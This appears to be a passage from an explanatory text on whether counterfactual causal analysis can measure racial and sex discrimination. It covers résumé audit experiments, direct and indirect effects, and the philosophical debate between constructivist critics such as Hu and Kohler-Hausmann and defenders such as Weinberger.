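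Weinberger objects that the metaphor does not explain why experimenters change names the way they do. Replacing "Greg" with "Brad" would also change the name, but the employer would learn nothing new about the applicant's race. The name matters because it is evidence of race, so it is a signal of race rather than a part of it.

### Experiments with names

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent nearly 5,000 fictional résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to them. They chose the names from birth records, asked people which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were more common among Black Americans but which respondents did not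 identify as Black.

About half of the résumés described stronger candidates, with more experience or fewer gaps in employment, for example. The figures are the shares that led to a callback:

| | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |

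Résumés with white-sounding names thus received 50% more callbacks. The experimenters assigned names to résumés at random, so applicants' backgrounds cannot confound the comparison. The first two rows each give a controlled direct effect, with résumé quality as the mediator. The last row averages these two effects over the mix of résumé quality that the experimenters chose.

To turn this into a natural direct effect, we would have to use the mix of résumés among real applicants. If 70% of white applicants had the stronger résumés, the gap would be 0.7 × 4.09 + 0.3 × 2.31 = 3.6 points. The correction is small here, and the difference between 4.09 and 2.31 could be due to chance. But an experimenter who sent out only excellent résumés might miss most of the discrimination that ordinary applicants face, or exaggerate it.

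Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) used the same method on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictional applications for jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit of one company's records could easily include too few applications to detect a gap of two percentage points.

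Both experiments leave the indirect effect unmeasured because the experimenters wrote the qualifications themselves, so race could not affect them through segregated schooling or an earlier job lost to prejudice. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results cover only the part of the indirect path that runs from qualifications to decision. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white-sounding names by 2.3 percentage points. If being Black made an applicant 20 percentage points less likely to have a stronger résumé, the natural indirect effect through this measure of quality would be −0.2 × 2.3, or about −0.5 percentage points. The 20-point figure would have to come from a study of real people, with the assumptions such a study needs.

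### Are qualifications effects of the trait, or part of it?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the sociologist and legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the counterfactual method reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name, which an experimenter can swap while the rest of the person stays the same. In her view, this is the main problem, and the debate about manipulation misses it. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to find out how people in New York treat white men. The sketch, like the experiments with names, shows that people can get round the practical obstacles to manipulation.

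Kohler-Hausmann starts from the constructivist view that racial categories arose from social practices, including slavery, colonisation and segregated housing and schools. On this view, the signs of race matter because of the social position they indicate. She imagines a society where people called Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who concluded that people make way for capes would have missed that they are deferring to the Royals' social position.

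In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, the argument becomes an objection to causal diagrams. Lily Hu is a philosopher, and the two build the argument in steps:

- A causal diagram assumes modularity, which means that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. The natural effects rely on this when they put one sex into the equation for qualifications and the other into the equation for hiring.
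- Modularity makes sense only if the variables are distinct things. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom do not cause a water molecule. They constitute it, and if we remove one of the hydrogen atoms, what remains is no longer water.
- Social categories also have constituents. If belief in the Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is, we cannot ask for the effect of Catholicism apart from that belief. A particular Catholic may reject it, but the religion would be a different one if it had never included it.
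- The same may be true of sex. Part of what it means to be a woman in our society, on this view, is that people expect women to prefer some subjects to others and that women do apply for them more often. In the Berkeley diagram, choice of department would then be part of sex and not an effect of it.

They also argue that the patterns analysts call indirect effects are what make the direct effect discriminatory. A committee that rejected applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes do not affect anyone's schooling or career, so the rejection would not add to a wider pattern of disadvantage. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would be a more serious kind of wrong.

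If this criticism is correct, there is no arrow from sex to qualifications, because nothing causes a part of itself. The natural direct effect would compare a man with a woman who lacks some of what being a woman involves. The natural indirect effect would compare a man with a man who has been given part of what it is to be a woman, and we would be treating the difference as an effect of sex. In the running example, −0.16 and −0.10 would be the effects of two parts of sex, and neither would be more direct than the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the distinction has little moral or metaphysical justification.

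The criticism would also apply to the court's test in *Carson*, which changes the employee's race and keeps "everything else" the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, reports the view that such a test treats race as mere skin colour. The criticism also applies to path-by-path refinements, since the analyst still switches race at the top of a diagram, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes.

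But the argument has to be made separately for each mediator. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that papal infallibility cannot be a separate variable if it is part of Catholicism, but they do not insist that it is. A degree in a subject most people consider masculine may be part of what sex means in a society. It is much less plausible that a forklift licence is, so an auditor who accepts the constructivist view of sex could still treat the licence as a mediator.

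Even if the rest of the criticism is wrong, natural effects can mispredict what would happen if society changed. In the running example, the forecast for the education programme assumed that employers would go on treating women as before. But employers might mark down qualified women partly because they think of the qualification as a man's. Once as many women as men had it, employers might hire 70% of qualified women instead of 60%. Women's hiring rate would then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, and the programme would close 14 points of the gap instead of 8. A programme that provoked resentment would close fewer than 8. Changing the name on one application avoids this problem because one application will not alter what employers think of women.

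### What a perception of race includes

Replacing race with perceived race still leaves it unclear what the model changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what an employer perceives on reading a Black-sounding name. If the name also makes the employer think the applicant is poor, the researcher has to decide whether this belief is part of perceiving race or a separate factor to remove.

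Suppose that Black-sounding names reduce callbacks by three percentage points, but by only two when the experimenter chooses names that suggest the same social class. The whole effect of perceiving race is three points. A researcher who reports two assumes that it is fair for an employer to act on a guess about class, even when the guess is based on race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often present such assumptions about fairness as technical decisions about confounding. For hiring, three points seems the better answer, because an employer who infers poverty from an applicant's race is still using race.

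They reach a more moderate conclusion than the earlier papers, accepting that researchers can test for discrimination provided the researchers state and defend both a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

### Defences of causal analysis

Weinberger accepts that race is socially constructed but denies that this makes it identical to its signs. He compares it with the authenticity of a painting. Social convention makes originals worth more than near-perfect copies, but a buyer who pays for an original wants a real one, not just a convincing certificate. A dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original.

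He calls this a signal manipulation. The experimenter gives the signal the value it would have had if the category had been different, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with names. A study of traffic stops did something similar without changing anything about the drivers, by comparing stops during the day with stops at night, when the police would find it harder to see a driver's race.

The natural indirect effect has the same form, with qualifications in place of the name. Weinberger notes that indirect effects in general are defined by manipulating a mediator in this way. The two cases differ in practice because researchers know which names women tend to have, but not which qualifications a particular man would have had as a woman.

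On the earlobe argument, he holds that a category's history may explain why the law protects it, but that we can still use a counterfactual test to find out whether an employer acted on the category. Giving someone a cape would show whether other people treat Royals differently on the pavement, even though it would not explain why Royals are privileged. He adds that employers are generally free to reject people they simply dislike, so a law against racial discrimination needs a way to distinguish those rejections from rejections because of race.

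Weinberger also accepts that his method has limits. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version with the candidates' sexes reversed, in which the actors copied the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male version of Hillary Clinton more than they had disliked Clinton. But people read the same smile differently on a man, so the result does not rule out that her sex had harmed her. A fairer test might have had the man smile less, but the experimenters would then have had to decide which other gestures to adjust. Weinberger concludes that the effect of sex has no clear causal meaning when the list of signals has no clear end. His method is therefore much better suited to written applications than to interviews.

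Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think Weinberger gives up too much of the constructivist view. To keep race separate from its signals, Weinberger has to treat university, neighbourhood and social class as signals too, which leaves race consisting of little except appearance and ancestry. Mossé and colleagues propose modelling race at a higher level than the features that make it up. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. Both explanations are true, and neither colour causes the other. Similarly, an employer might reject someone because of their name and also because of their race. Race and the name belong to separate models, so we don't have to treat them as independent causes in either model.

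This solves the problem if every change from one race to another has the same effect on the decision, whichever features change. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue. Replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, may affect an employer differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". In the running example, changing how the employer treats a man lowers the hiring rate by 16 points, and changing his qualifications lowers it by 10. If both the treatment and the qualifications count as part of sex, sex has no single effect until someone decides how to combine the two figures. Mossé and colleagues say that this decision is partly moral. An auditor who wanted to avoid it would have to report the figures separately, which amounts to reporting the natural effects under different names.

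They also warn that a résumé in an experiment may match few real applicants. If few Black applicants have the schools and addresses on a résumé that suits "Greg", replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" shows how employers treat an unusual group. This may still be the right comparison, for instance if we think Black and white graduates of the same school deserve the same chances. But finding no gap among such applicants would not show that employers treat other Black applicants fairly.

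### Which uses survive

The positions disagree less about the direct effect than about the indirect one:

| Position | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | survives as the effect of changing what the employer sees | undefined |
| Pearl | survives | survives |
| Sen and Wasow | the effect of some elements of the trait, such as the name | the effect of other elements, such as the neighbourhood |
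| Weinberger | survives where experimenters can isolate the signals | defined in a model, but experiments with names do not measure it |
| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | a response to signs of the trait, which only a moral argument can show to be discrimination | meaningless if the mediator is part of the trait |
| Mossé and colleagues | the effect of some constituents | the effect of others, if the mediator is a constituent |

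An auditor who wants to know how an employer treats applicants can therefore use the direct effect without settling what sex or race is. The safest approach is to average the effect over real members of one group, as in the calculation with perceived sex, and to list which features of the application would change. This approach also fits most complaints of direct discrimination, which concern what the employer did with the application it received.

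A policy maker can also use the indirect effect to forecast the result of blind hiring without choosing among these views. The prediction that blind hiring would leave a gap of ten points depends on the qualifications that men and women have now and on how the employer treats men, not on how the difference in qualifications arose. For Holland the ten points reflect a difference between two groups, for Pearl they can be an effect of sex, and for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann they may be part of what it means to be a woman in that job market.

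The choice matters when someone claims that the women would have been better qualified had they been men. Pearl's model can express that claim, but it does not specify what would have had to be different. Someone who blames the schools could instead ask what would have happened if teachers had given girls the same encouragement as boys. Somebody could have made that change, and a trial in schools could help answer the question.
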